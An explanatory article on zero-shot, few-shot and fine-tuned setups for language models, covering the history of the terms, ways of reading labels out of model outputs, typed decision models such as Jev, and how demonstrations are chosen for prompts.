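# Zero-shot and few-shot learning in NLP: definitions, evaluation pitfalls, and when prompted models match fine-tuned ones

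## What zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned mean

In natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, the terms zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned describe how a language model is set up to do a task. In zero-shot use, the prompt describes the task but gives no examples. In few-shot use, the prompt also includes a handful of worked examples. Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled examples, which changes the model itself. These terms are older than the models they now describe, and their older senses are still in use. When two papers both report a "few-shot" score, one may have used five labelled sentences and the other forty-five thousand.

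A language model is a program that gives a probability to every possible next token of a text, given the text so far. Tokens are words or fragments of words. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that are set by training. During training, the model predicts the next token of a passage, and the training algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts each weight slightly to make that token more likely. A pretrained model has already been trained this way on a very large body of general text, with no particular task in mind. OpenAI's GPT-3, the model that made few-shot prompting widely known, has 175 billion weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes its training on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia.

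### Labels, test sets and fine-tuning

Suppose a film site wants to sort its reviews into positive and negative, a task known as sentiment classification. One review reads: "The plot drags, but the last twenty minutes are worth the ticket." A label is the answer a person has assigned to an item, here "positive". The site's staff label some reviews and split them into three sets. The model learns from the training set. The staff use the development set to choose between versions of the system, including which settings and prompt wording to use and when to stop training. They use the test set once, at the end, to estimate how well the finished system will do on reviews nobody has labelled. If they pick a version because of its test score, that score will tend to be too high.

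The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test items that a classifier gets right. It misleads when one label dominates. If 900 of 1,000 test reviews are positive, a program that answers "positive" every time reaches 90 per cent accuracy and finds no negative review at all. F1 is stricter. For one label, precision is the share of items given that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of items deserving it that received it. F1 combines the two:

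F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, used GPT-4 to select relevant papers and checked its choices against 100 human judgements. GPT-4 had a precision of 89 per cent and a recall of 75 per cent, which gives an F1 of 81 per cent. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label. The program that always answers "positive" has an F1 of about 0.95 on positive reviews and 0 on negative ones, so its macro-F1 is about 0.47.

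Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues training on labelled examples of one task. For classification, the usual choice has been an encoder of the BERT family, named after a model Google released in 2018. BERT is pretrained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides of the gap. It turns a review into a list of numbers, h, and the developer adds one small layer that computes softmax(Wh + b), a probability for each label. Training then adjusts W, b and normally all of BERT's own weights to make the correct labels more probable. The film site might train on 1,000 labelled reviews and keep 200 more as a development set, for a label budget (every labelled example used to build the system) of 1,200. The finished classifier can only take the text of a review alone and return two probabilities.

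Adjusting every weight of a much larger model takes a lot of memory, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common way to reduce it. LoRA freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, LoRA trains 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million, or one in 256. QLoRA does the same but stores the frozen weights in compressed form.

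The alternative to all of this is to leave the weights alone and write a prompt, the text that a model receives before it produces anything. A zero-shot prompt for the film site could be:

```
Classify the film review as positive or negative.

The plot drags, but the last twenty minutes are worth the ticket. =>
```

The same prompt with two demonstrations, as worked examples in a prompt are called, is a 2-shot prompt:

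```
Classify the film review as positive or negative.

Two hours of people shouting in corridors. => negative
I have already booked to see it again. => positive
The plot drags, but the last twenty minutes are worth the ticket. =>
```

In both zero-shot and few-shot prompting, the model continues the text, as it did in pretraining. For a favorable review, a good continuation is "positive". Answering doesn't change the model's weights, so the next review needs the whole prompt again.

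### The definitions in the GPT-3 paper

Brown and colleagues defined four settings and ordered them by how much task-specific data each needs. Most later work on prompting follows these definitions.

- Fine-tuning updates the weights on a labelled dataset for the task, typically of thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples.
- Few-shot gives the model K demonstrations when it is used, and allows no weight updates.
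- One-shot is the same with a single demonstration, alongside a description of the task in ordinary language.
- Zero-shot allows no demonstrations, only the description.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, typically put between 10 and 100 demonstrations in the prompt. This number, K, was how many fitted into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens, the longest text it could take in at once. The paper drew the demonstrations at random from the task's training set. Where a task had separate development and test sets, it tried several values of K on the development set and ran the best one on the test set. Labelled examples outside the prompt could therefore affect a few-shot score, so later authors distinguish "true" few-shot work, where the few demonstrations are the only labelled data available, from "tuned" few-shot work.

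"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" treats one-shot as its own category because it resembles the way people receive some tasks. Workers on crowdsourcing sites, for example, often get instructions and one example. The paper describes zero-shot as the most convenient setting but sometimes an unfair one. Asked to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash, even a person would not know what columns to include, and a demonstration would show them.

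When "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" introduced GPT-3 in 2020, fine-tuning gave the strongest results on many benchmarks, and GPT-3 with demonstrations only sometimes matched it. The paper notes that fine-tuning needs a new dataset for every task and that a model may learn accidental patterns from a narrow training set.

The paper also popularised the term "in-context learning". Brown and colleagues used it for doing a task from an instruction, demonstrations or both. In everyday use it mostly means working from demonstrations, with the weights fixed. Schulhoff and colleagues, who keep the broad sense, call the word "learn" misleading, since the prompt may only specify a task that the training data already covered. For example, a model that translates "cheese" into French on request must have learned its French in training. Brown and colleagues deliberately left this open, intending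 their terms to cover both learning a task from scratch and recognising one from training.

They were also clearing up earlier confusion. Some researchers had used "zero-shot transfer" for any method without weight updates, even one that put demonstrations in the prompt, so the 2-shot prompt above would have counted as zero-shot.

### Unseen classes and N-way K-shot

Before prompting, "zero-shot" meant recognising classes that were omitted from a classifier's training set. The term dates from 2009, when Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, in *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, asked whether this was possible. Their method needs a description of every class, including those without examples. Dog, for example, is described by answers to set questions: furry, has a tail, does not breathe underwater, carnivorous, not slow-moving. The classifier learns to predict the answers from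 the raw input, then returns the class whose answers are closest to its predictions. They tested it on brain scans of nine people thinking about 60 different words. After training on 58 words, the classifier had to tell apart scans for the other two. With descriptions supplied by human raters, it was right 80.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

A year earlier, Chang, Ratinov and colleagues (2008), in *Importance of Semantic Representation*, had introduced "dataless" classification, which is close to modern zero-shot text classification. They observed that people can file a document under "baseball" or "politics" without training because they know what the words mean. Their program represented each document and category name as a weighted list of Wikipedia articles that shared its vocabulary, then chose the category whose list was closest to the document's. On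 ten two-way problems built from internet newsgroups, it averaged 85.29 per cent accuracy with no labelled data. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method, reached 71.71 per cent after training on ten labelled examples and 92.41 per cent after a hundred. When the program could also learn from unlabelled documents, its best version reached 92.70 per cent.

Those were easy problems, such as telling posts about motorcycles from posts about Microsoft Windows, and the researchers had rewritten the newsgroup names into fuller descriptions ("mac" became "macintosh apple"). This was essentially prompt-writing, twelve years before GPT-3. *On Dataless Hierarchical Text Classification* (Song and Roth, 2014) found that a version that trained itself on unlabelled text was competitive with supervised training on thousands of labels.

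*Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (Yin, Hay and Roth, 2019) separates two definitions of zero-shot that allow very different amounts of labelled data. Under the "restrictive" definition, a system trains on labelled examples of some classes and must then choose among those and new ones. Under the "wild" definition, it sees no labelled data for any of the classes. The paper's benchmark includes Yahoo questions on ten topics, and the restrictive version supplies 130,000 labelled questions for each of five topics. A system can therefore train on 650,000 labels and still count as zero-shot, because the other five topics are new to it. The wild version has no training set and is the closer precursor of zero-shot prompting. Yin and colleagues' own system for it had trained on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

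"Few-shot" has a similar past. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, worked mainly on images, with a set-up called N-way k-shot. The system receives k labelled examples of each of N classes absent from its training, the "support set", and must sort new items into those N classes. Guessing gives a score of 1/N. Their network predicts the label of a new item x̂ as a weighted vote of the support examples:

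ŷ = Σ a(x̂, xᵢ) yᵢ

where each yᵢ is the label of a support example xᵢ and a(x̂, xᵢ) measures how similar that example is to the new item. The similarity measure is what has to be learned, and Vinyals and colleagues trained it on thousands of imitation tests, or episodes. For each one they drew a few classes from the training data, then a small support set and some further items from those classes, and adjusted the weights so that the network labelled the further items correctly given the support set. On a benchmark with 80 training classes and 20 test classes, the network reached 46.6 per cent accuracy in choosing among five new classes with one example of each, and 60.0 per cent with five.

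NLP researchers adopted this setup for relation classification, the task of naming how two things mentioned in a sentence are related. *Exploring Task Difficulty for Few-Shot Relation Extraction* (2021) gives the example of "candidate", the relation between an election and a person or party standing in it. The standard dataset, FewRel, has 100 relations with 700 sentences each, and *Multi-Level Matching and Aggregation Network for Few-Shot Relation Classification* (2019) describes the usual split: 64 relations for training, 16 for development and 20 for testing. In a "5-way 1-shot" test, the system sees five labelled sentences, one for each of five relations, but it has already trained on 64 × 700 = 44,800 labelled sentences for other relations.

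Brown and colleagues argued that their few-shot setting belonged with this older work because in both, a system learns from a broad range of tasks and then adapts quickly to a new one. The older work built those tasks from curated, labelled classes, while GPT-3 learned from tasks implicit in web text.

### "Few-shot" methods that train

In the older literature, few-shot learning could include updating a model's weights on the few examples. Vinyals and colleagues fine-tuned some of their networks on the support set and noted that the setting was still one-shot, since they used only one example per class. Several well-known "few-shot" methods in NLP also train the model on the few examples, and are best called few-shot fine-tuning.

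Pattern-exploiting training (PET), by Timo Schick and Hinrich Schütze, rewrites each labelled example as a sentence with a gap. The film review becomes "The plot drags, but the last twenty minutes are worth the ticket. It was ___", with "great" standing for positive and "terrible" for negative. A BERT-style model, already trained to fill gaps, trains further on a few such sentences. Several models trained this way then label a larger set of unlabelled text, and a final classifier learns from their labels.

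SetFit, published in 2022, does not use prompts. It takes a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers and trains it on pairs of examples, so that two positive reviews end up close together and a positive and a negative one end up far apart. A simple classifier then learns to separate the groups. Sixteen labelled reviews, eight of each kind, can form up to 120 pairs, which helps explain how so few labels can be enough to train the model.

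A comparison of "few-shot" results for SetFit and GPT-3 therefore sets a small model fine-tuned on the labeled examples against a large model whose weights stay fixed. The comparison can be fair if both had the same number of labeled examples.

### What "zero-shot" means after instruction tuning

The other ambiguity is newer and affects nearly every model in use. It comes from instruction tuning, which means training a language model on a large mixture of labelled datasets with every example phrased as an instruction. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) gathered 62 datasets, wrote ten instruction templates for each, and fine-tuned a Google model of 137 billion weights on the mixture to produce FLAN. With no demonstrations, and with the template that did best on development data, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. In *Multitask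 Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) built T0 in much the same way from a model of 11 billion weights. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets at about a sixteenth of its size.

Researchers disagree on how large a model has to be for instruction tuning to help. Wei and colleagues found that it made models of 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks. Sanh and colleagues found a benefit at 3 billion, and suspected that their different style of pretraining and more varied prompts explained the difference.

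Both groups used the term "zero-shot" carefully. Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and counted a dataset as unseen only if the model had trained on nothing from its cluster. They admit that the sorting is partly a matter of judgement. To test inference between sentences, for example, they trained a separate copy of FLAN without any inference datasets. That copy had still trained on labelled sentiment data phrased as instructions. If it were given the film prompt above, the prompt would be zero-shot because it contains no examples, but the model would already have trained on sentiment analysis.

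A single paper can use "zero-shot" in both senses. T0 was not trained on the datasets that Brown and colleagues used to evaluate GPT-3. T0+ was trained on them, and T0++ added most of SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. When Sanh and colleagues report that T0++ outperforms FLAN on COPA, a SuperGLUE test of everyday cause and effect, they are comparing a model trained on COPA with one that was not. Readers can check this because the paper lists each model's training datasets. Most commercial models have no such list, so a "zero-shot" score for one of them shows only that the prompt contained no examples.

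Even without instruction tuning, "zero-shot" does not quite have its old meaning. Sanh and colleagues point out that many web pages are just lists of trivia questions with their answers, which are labelled training data for question answering whether or not anyone intended them that way.

### What each setting costs

A prompted model has to process its instructions and any demonstrations on every call. If each film review is 50 tokens long and the instruction is 10, a zero-shot prompt is 60 tokens and a 2-shot prompt is 160. A 100-shot prompt would be 5,060 tokens, but GPT-3's context window could fit just under forty demonstrations of this length. Some providers now charge less for text that repeats from one call to the next, which reduces the expense but doesn't eliminate it. The fine-tuned encoder processes only the 50 tokens of the review, and with roughly 300 million weights it is nearly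 600 times smaller than GPT-3. However, someone has to label data and train it first, then keep it running.

| Setting | Labelled data | What changes in the model | Paid at each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | None in the prompt; instruction tuning may have used plenty, including for the same task | Nothing | A large model reads the instruction and the input |
| Few-shot prompt | k demonstrations, plus any labels spent on choosing them or k | Nothing | A large model reads the instruction, all k demonstrations and the input |
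| Few-shot fine-tuning (PET, SetFit) | A few examples per class; PET also uses unlabelled text | The weights of a small model | A small model reads the input |
| Fine-tuned encoder | Often thousands of examples; 1,200 for the film site | All the weights, plus a new output layer | A small model reads the input |
| LoRA adapter on a large model | Training and development examples, as for an encoder | Small added matrices; the original weights stay frozen | A large model reads the input, often with a short instruction |
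| Older zero-shot (unseen classes) | Often many examples of other classes, none of the new ones | Weights trained on the other classes | A model compares the input with descriptions of the classes |
| Older few-shot (N-way K-shot) | Many examples of other classes, and K for each of N new ones | Weights trained over many small tasks; sometimes a further update on the K examples | A model compares the input with the N × K examples |

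## How a prompted model's output becomes a label

The film site's prompt ends at "=>". The language model then returns either a probability for every possible next token or, if the site lets it continue, a stretch of text. The readout is the rule that turns this output into a label, here "positive" or "negative". Changing the readout can change the score a lot, even though the model stays the same. In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, Azizi, Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) ran a 7-billion-weight version of the language model Qwen2.5 on a test of which support tickets to escalate. It got 78.9 per cent right when they compared the probabilities of the two option names, and 93.0 per cent when they let it write a reply and searched the reply for an option.

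### Comparing the probabilities of the label words

The simplest readout ignores every token except the label words. Write x for the whole prompt, review included, and L for the set of allowed labels. The answer is

ŷ = argmax P(ℓ | x), over all ℓ in L

or in words, the label with the highest probability. Take the review from the previous section, "The plot drags, but the last twenty minutes are worth the ticket", and suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.20 and "negative" 0.25. The site records "negative". If it also wants a confidence, it divides each number by their sum and gets 0.44 and 0.56.

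The probability of a label is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so labels of several tokens, such as "science and technology", tend to score lower and need a correction. One correction divides the log probability by the number of tokens in the label, giving log P(ℓ | x) / |ℓ|. Another compares only the first token at which the labels differ. In Azizi and colleagues' ticket test, the two corrections agreed to within the margin of error in every condition.

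A harder problem comes from the other 0.55 of the probability in the film example, which went to words the site doesn't check. Suppose 0.15 of it went to "good", 0.10 to "favourable" and 0.05 to "bad". The model has then put 0.45 on wordings of a positive verdict and 0.30 on wordings of a negative one, but the readout still returns "negative". Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. In their example, "computer" and "PC" split the probability of a single answer, but only one of them is on the list.

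*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss by adding up, over all labels, the probability of every wording of a label minus the probability of the label itself:

SFC = Σ (P(G_ℓ | x) − P(ℓ | x))

Here G_ℓ is the set of all wordings that mean ℓ. In the film example the sum is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. Nobody can list every synonym in practice, but if the total probability outside the label words is smaller than the gap between the top two labels, competition can't have changed the answer. With "positive" at 0.70 and "negative" at 0.20, only 0.10 is left over, and adding all of it to "negative" would still leave "positive" ahead. At 0.20 and 0.25, the gap is 0.05 and the remainder is 0.55, so competition could have changed the answer.

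Holtzman and colleagues proposed scoring each label by how much the input raises its probability. The score is P(ℓ | x) divided by the label's probability in the same kind of task before the model has seen the particular input. If "positive" starts at 0.10 and "negative" at 0.30, the ratios for the film review are 2.0 and 0.83, and the answer flips to "positive". The other obvious fix is to list the options in the prompt, which usually moves the stray probability onto them. As the title of the 2023 paper states, this does not always improve accuracy, because a model can put all its probability on the two labels and still give more to the wrong one.

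### Asking whether the text implies the label

Yin and colleagues avoided label words. Their method writes a sentence for each label, such as "The reviewer recommends the film" and "The reviewer advises against the film", and pairs each one with the review. An entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, then scores each pair. The method chooses the label whose sentence has the highest probability of being implied by the review. Synonyms no longer compete for probability, because the label's wording is part of the input and the model's output is always one of the same few verdicts.

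The wording of the sentences now matters instead. Our review supports "The reviewer enjoyed the film" less firmly than "The reviewer recommends the film", though a site might use either to stand for "positive". The method also needs one run per label, which becomes a burden when a task has seventy-seven labels rather than two.

Judging labels one at a time also works less well when the right answer depends on the alternatives, as with "none of the above" or "the closest match". The best evidence for this comes from a related method. Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, compared ways of reading decisions out of Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, on the 231 public questions from the JevBench test. A system that asked about each option in a separate prompt got 76.2 per cent right, against 81.4 per cent when one prompt showed all the options. Separate judgements do let an entailment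 model accept more than one label, which is useful when a news story is about both business and politics.

### Scoring a letter for each option

The prompt can also list the options and ask for a letter:

```
Is this film review positive or negative?
The plot drags, but the last twenty minutes are worth the ticket.
A. positive
B. negative
Answer with one letter.
```

The readout compares the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. Inside the model, the last step of the computation turns the prompt into a list of numbers, h, and multiplies it by a row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, keep only the rows for the letters, w₁ to w_K, and compute

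p_k = exp(w_k · h) / Σ exp(w_j · h), summing over the K options

Each option's letter is a single token, so one pass over the prompt gives the probability of every option. Surface-form competition almost disappears. Geuter and colleagues measured the share of next-token probability on the available letters, which averaged above 99.4 per cent for every model they tried and 99.99 per cent for Google's Gemma 4 31B.

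Letters can label at most 26 options, and Geuter and colleagues' version stops at 16, but Banking77, a standard set of customer questions to a bank, has 77 categories. Li and Wagle number the options instead and end the prompt with "Best answer: [", so that the model has to complete the bracket. They score the closing bracket along with the number. Otherwise, on a model that reads numbers digit by digit, the probability of "1" would include the start of "12" and "17". Even with more than 150 options, this takes only one to three short extra steps after the model has read the prompt. Qwen3.5-4B reached 69.0 per cent on Banking77 this way with no training on the task.

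On a shorter list, the two schemes score almost the same. Geuter and colleagues tried both on Gemma 4 31B and got 80.5 with numbers and 79.6 with letters, on a 100-point scale that combines accuracy with the quality of the probabilities. They kept letters because letters need only one pass.

### Generating a reply and parsing it

Most people who classify text with a commercial chat model never see its probabilities. They let it write a reply and run a small program, the parser, that looks for a label in the text. If the reply to the film prompt is "positive", any parser will find the label. If it is "Mixed, but on balance I'd call this a positive review", a parser that searches for the word will still find it, but one that accepts only the bare label will fail. The search would also label "Hardly a positive review" as positive, and nothing would flag the error.

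Dwivedi and Soni's *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (July 2026) gives the clearest measurement of the effect of a poor parser. They tested five models on 200 articles from AG News, a collection of news stories in four classes: World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. They gave each model between zero and eight demonstrations and told it to reply with the category name only. They scored the replies from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, twice, first with a parser they describe as a substring match and then with a corrected parser that searches for a pattern.

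| Llama 3.3 70B on AG News | No demonstrations | Five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Replies the original parser could not read | 19.5% | 76% |
| Replies the corrected parser could not read | 0% | 2% |
| Macro-F1, original parser | 0.796 | 0.256 |
| Macro-F1, corrected parser | 0.907 | 0.785 |

Dwivedi and Soni say the parser deflated the score by up to 206 per cent, which is the rise from 0.256 to 0.785 as a percentage of the lower score. Measured against the higher score, the original parser's result was about two-thirds too low.

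In the original row, macro-F1 falls by 0.54 between zero and five examples, which suggests that examples badly hurt this model. With the corrected parser, it falls by 0.12. More than three-quarters of the apparent effect came from the parser, because the number of examples changed how the model phrased its replies, and the original parser scored the phrasing along with the answer. A strict parser can also make examples look more helpful than they are. If a model rambles without examples but copies the format after seeing one, its score will rise even if it is no better at the task. Strict parsing also distorts comparisons between models, since Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini produced no unreadable replies on the same task.

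The paper's explanation of why the parser failed is less convincing than its numbers. Its example of a failed reply is a long sentence that ends by classifying the article as World, but the printed substring code accepts a label anywhere in a reply, so it would have found "World". The sentence is also longer than the study's 20-token limit for replies. The corrected code, as printed, only adds accepted ways of writing "Science/Technology", which could not fix the parsing of 148 of 200 replies when only 51 of the articles were about science. A parser that accepted only the bare label would fit the results better. The lesson about the size of the error still holds, but anyone copying the fix should test it on real replies first.

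Searching a reply for a label can return the wrong one. The printed substring code checks the labels in a fixed order, presumably starting with World, as in the prompt. It would then label the reply "Sports, since this covers the World Cup" as World, and a count of unreadable replies would not include this error. Dwivedi and Soni recommend reporting the share of unreadable replies beside every score and keeping a sample of the raw text, which could reveal such errors.

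### Typed decision models

A newer kind of model needs no parser because it doesn't generate text. TypeSafe AI released the first, Jev, in September 2026. The developer sends a state (the text to judge), a question and a set of options, and Jev returns a probability for each option. Ling, Xue and Ye (2026), in *Jev in the Wild*, list its three question types: Choice picks among named options, Noul answers yes or no, and Score places the input on a scale. They found 2,170 public software projects using Jev a week after release.

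The attraction is speed and price. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe founder Almeida (2026) quotes response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a charge of $0.042 per million input tokens, with free output. Almeida also writes that Jev "can't hallucinate". This is true in the sense that Jev can't return an option the developer didn't list, though it can still choose the wrong option from the list.

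TypeSafe has not published Jev's design, but developers soon released open models that accept the same kind of request. Azizi and colleagues describe two of them, LAYA and VON, which are encoders of around 400 million weights, small next to any chat model. The program inserts a marker token into the input for each option. The encoder reads the whole input at once and computes a number z_i at each marker, and a softmax turns these into probabilities:

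p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ exp(z_j / τ)

The constant τ, called a temperature, makes the probabilities more or less extreme without changing which is highest.

Each option has a short label and a written definition. For the film site, "positive" might be defined as "the reviewer would tell a friend to buy a ticket, whatever the complaints". With this definition, we can decide how to label our review, which is arguable from the word "positive" alone. So it matters a lot whether the model uses the definition.

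### When the label overrides its definition

Azizi and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by changing labels and definitions separately. They used 833 items from three ordinary classification tasks, including film-review sentiment, and PolicyBench, a set of artificial support tickets they built so that only the definition contained the rule for escalating a ticket. Half the tickets called for escalation, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The table shows accuracy in per cent for one LAYA model and for Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model whose answers they obtained by scoring the option names.

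| What the model saw for each option | LAYA, ordinary tasks | LAYA, PolicyBench | Qwen2.5-7B, PolicyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful label and its definition | 84.9 | 74.2 | 78.9 |
| Meaningful label only | 85.6 | 56.9 | 50.0 |
| "A" or "B" and the definition | 79.7 | 89.3 | 90.9 |
| Another option's label and the correct definition | 13.6 | 83.6 | 83.5 |
| Neither | 56.9 | 52.8 | 51.6 |

On the ordinary tasks, deleting every definition did not lower LAYA's score. This alone is weak evidence that LAYA relies on label names, since "positive" hardly needs defining. The 13.6 per cent result is much stronger evidence. When a label contradicted its definition, LAYA followed the label nearly every time, although it scored 79.7 per cent with the definitions alone. On PolicyBench, where only the definitions determined the answer, naming the options "escalate" and "hold" instead of A and B lowered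 the score by 15.1 points for LAYA and 12.0 for Qwen2.5-7B.

On PolicyBench, both models still scored well above chance with meaningful labels, which they could only have done by using the definitions, so "override" is too strong a word for those results. Swapping "escalate" and "hold" so that each named the wrong option even raised LAYA's accuracy, from 74.2 to 83.6 per cent. Azizi and colleagues suggest that the two words push models towards different answers under different rules. The same swap lowered a second LAYA model's accuracy from 79.1 to 53.0 per cent.

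Researchers had earlier found that renaming options changed Jev's answers, and attributed this to the part of the model that scores the options. The Qwen2.5-7B result counts against that explanation, since that model has no such part. Azizi and colleagues traced the effect to one line of code. LAYA writes each option into its input as the label followed by the definition, while VON writes only the definition and uses the label to name the answer afterwards. VON's accuracy was identical under every set of labels. Deleting the label from LAYA's input, with no change to its weights, eliminated its sensitivity to labels. Adding the label to VON's input reduced its accuracy from 85.1 to 22.8 per cent on ordinary tasks with contradictory labels. They did not test Jev, so the cause there is still a guess.

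Their check for any such model is to send the same request twice, renaming the options A and B the second time, and compare the probabilities. If they differ, the labels are affecting the decision. The letters help when the definition contains a rule that the name doesn't, but on the ordinary tasks they lowered LAYA's score by five points. The model's confidence is no safeguard. With normal labels, a correct answer from LAYA had a higher confidence than an incorrect one 81 per cent of the time. With contradictory labels that fell to 24 per cent, so a site that sent only low-confidence cases to a person would tend to send correct answers and miss the errors.

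Leaving the label out did not solve every problem. Azizi and colleagues also put "Is it false that" in front of yes/no questions, which should reverse the answer. All four typed models, including VON, returned nearly the same probability with and without the phrase for almost every question. An ordinary language model with 1.5 billion weights did somewhat better, but failed to reverse its answer on about 80 per cent of the questions.

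### Ordinary language models as decision models

If a language model can score options directly, a special model for the task may not be needed. Few early papers on typed models checked whether it was. An audit cited by Azizi and colleagues found that only 5 of the 26 papers where the comparison made sense included an ordinary language model with its answers taken from its label probabilities.

Li and Wagle made that comparison in October 2026 on the 231 JevBench questions. They tested their numbered-option readout on Qwen3.5-4B, without further training, alongside other systems built on the same model.

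| System, all on Qwen3.5-4B | Trained further for decisions? | JevBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered options, scored | No | 81.4% |
| Numbered options, generated as text | No | 81.4% |
| Letters, scored (SemIf) | No | 80.5% |
| Fine-tuned decision model (reflex 4B) | Yes | 79.7% |
| Li and Wagle's own LoRA adapter | Yes | 84.0% |

The 1.7-point gap between the untrained model and reflex 4B amounts to four questions, so it is best treated as a tie. The adapter's lead is hardly firmer, since it correctly answered 13 questions that the untrained model missed but missed 7 that the untrained model got right. Across six larger public tests, mostly of knowledge and reasoning, the untrained model averaged 78.6 per cent, reflex 4B 78.8 and the letter readout 75.4, so the choice of readout mattered more than the training. Model size also matters, as a model with 0.6 billion weights scored only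 56.7 per cent on JevBench with the same numbered readout.

Geuter and colleagues compared Jev with models that had no further training, on 2,352 questions that they assembled to resemble JevBench. They used their letter readout and the 100-point scale described above. Gemma 4 31B scored 79.6 and Jev 80.1. Qwen3.5-4B scored 63.6, so a small model without further training does not match Jev, though it matches some of Jev's open imitators. Gemma also needs instruction tuning, since with the same plain prompt the instruction-tuned version scored 78.9 and the version that had only been pretrained scored 64.0. Jev did better on six public tests of mostly general knowledge, with an average accuracy of 92.9 per cent against 89.5 for a Gemma 4 31B that Geuter and colleagues had fine-tuned for decisions.

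Gemma's 79.6 also depends on temperature scaling. Its raw letter probabilities were far too confident and gave 72.9. Geuter and colleagues then divided the model's scores by a temperature before the softmax, 6.0 for Choice questions and 7.2 for yes/no questions. They fitted both temperatures on labelled questions from other tasks, so the result used some labels, although it counts as zero-shot because the prompt contained no examples.

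## Which examples go into the prompt

Even with the readout fixed, the choice of demonstrations can change a score by several points. *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports five runs of GPT-3 on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Each run used different demonstrations, drawn at random from the training set. Four runs scored between 93.9 and 95.8 per cent, and the other scored 86.9.

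### Random and balanced draws

Random selection takes k labelled examples from a pool, usually the training set, regardless of their content. Brown and colleagues chose GPT-3's demonstrations this way. The sample tends to have the same imbalance as the pool. If nine-tenths of the film site's labelled reviews are positive, eight random ones will all be positive 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸).

In *In-Context Fixation*, Ming Liu (2026) tested six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on prompts whose demonstrations all have the same label. One task was to sort descriptions like "barks, fetches sticks" into dog and cat. When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", every model's accuracy on the dog descriptions was 12 per cent or lower, against 51 to 86 per cent with balanced labels. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 42 per cent with seven "cat" labels to zero with eight. The tasks were tiny,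 and these models had no instruction tuning. In an instruction-tuned Llama model, putting the prompt in chat format cut the gap to 18 points, though this helped some model families more than others.

A class-balanced draw avoids the problem by taking the same number of random examples from each label. *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (2020) used one per class, though while fine-tuning the model. But on several hate-speech datasets where one label dominates, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports lower accuracy with balanced demonstrations than with a draw that kept the natural proportions. A natural draw shows the model which label is common, and predicting that label more often raises accuracy. The film site wants to find its rare negative reviews, so it may still prefer a balanced draw.

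A single demonstration cannot balance the labels. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested five models of roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with one example in the prompt. For most of the models, the example's label significantly affected the score, and an example where the second sentence did follow worked best. On Banking77, balance is difficult because even one example of each intent requires 77 demonstrations.

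### Fetching the nearest examples

If the 77 intents are equally common, eight random demonstrations include the right one for a given customer about one time in ten. Liu and colleagues therefore chose new demonstrations for every query. Their method relies on a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It has four steps:

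1. Encode every labelled input in the pool and store the vectors.
2. Encode the new input with the same encoder.
3. Compute the similarity between the new vector q and each stored vector v. A common measure is the cosine, q · v / (|q| |v|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
4. Put the k most similar examples in the prompt with their labels, followed by the new input.

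Suppose a customer writes to a bank, "The machine took an extra £2 when I got cash out." A real encoder would turn this message into hundreds of numbers with no obvious meaning. This example uses three, standing for fees, cash machines and cards, and the message becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0). All the vectors below have length 1, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For the first row, the cosine is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96.

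| Message in the labelled pool | Intent | Vector | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why was I charged for using an ATM? | cash withdrawal charge | (0.80, 0.60, 0) | 0.96 |
| Do withdrawals cost anything? | cash withdrawal charge | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.94 |
| The cash machine refused my card | declined cash withdrawal | (0, 0.80, 0.60) | 0.64 |
| Is there a charge for topping up by card? | top-up by card charge | (0.80, 0, 0.60) | 0.48 |
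| There's a fee on my restaurant payment | card payment fee | (0.60, 0, 0.80) | 0.36 |
| My new card still hasn't arrived | card arrival | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

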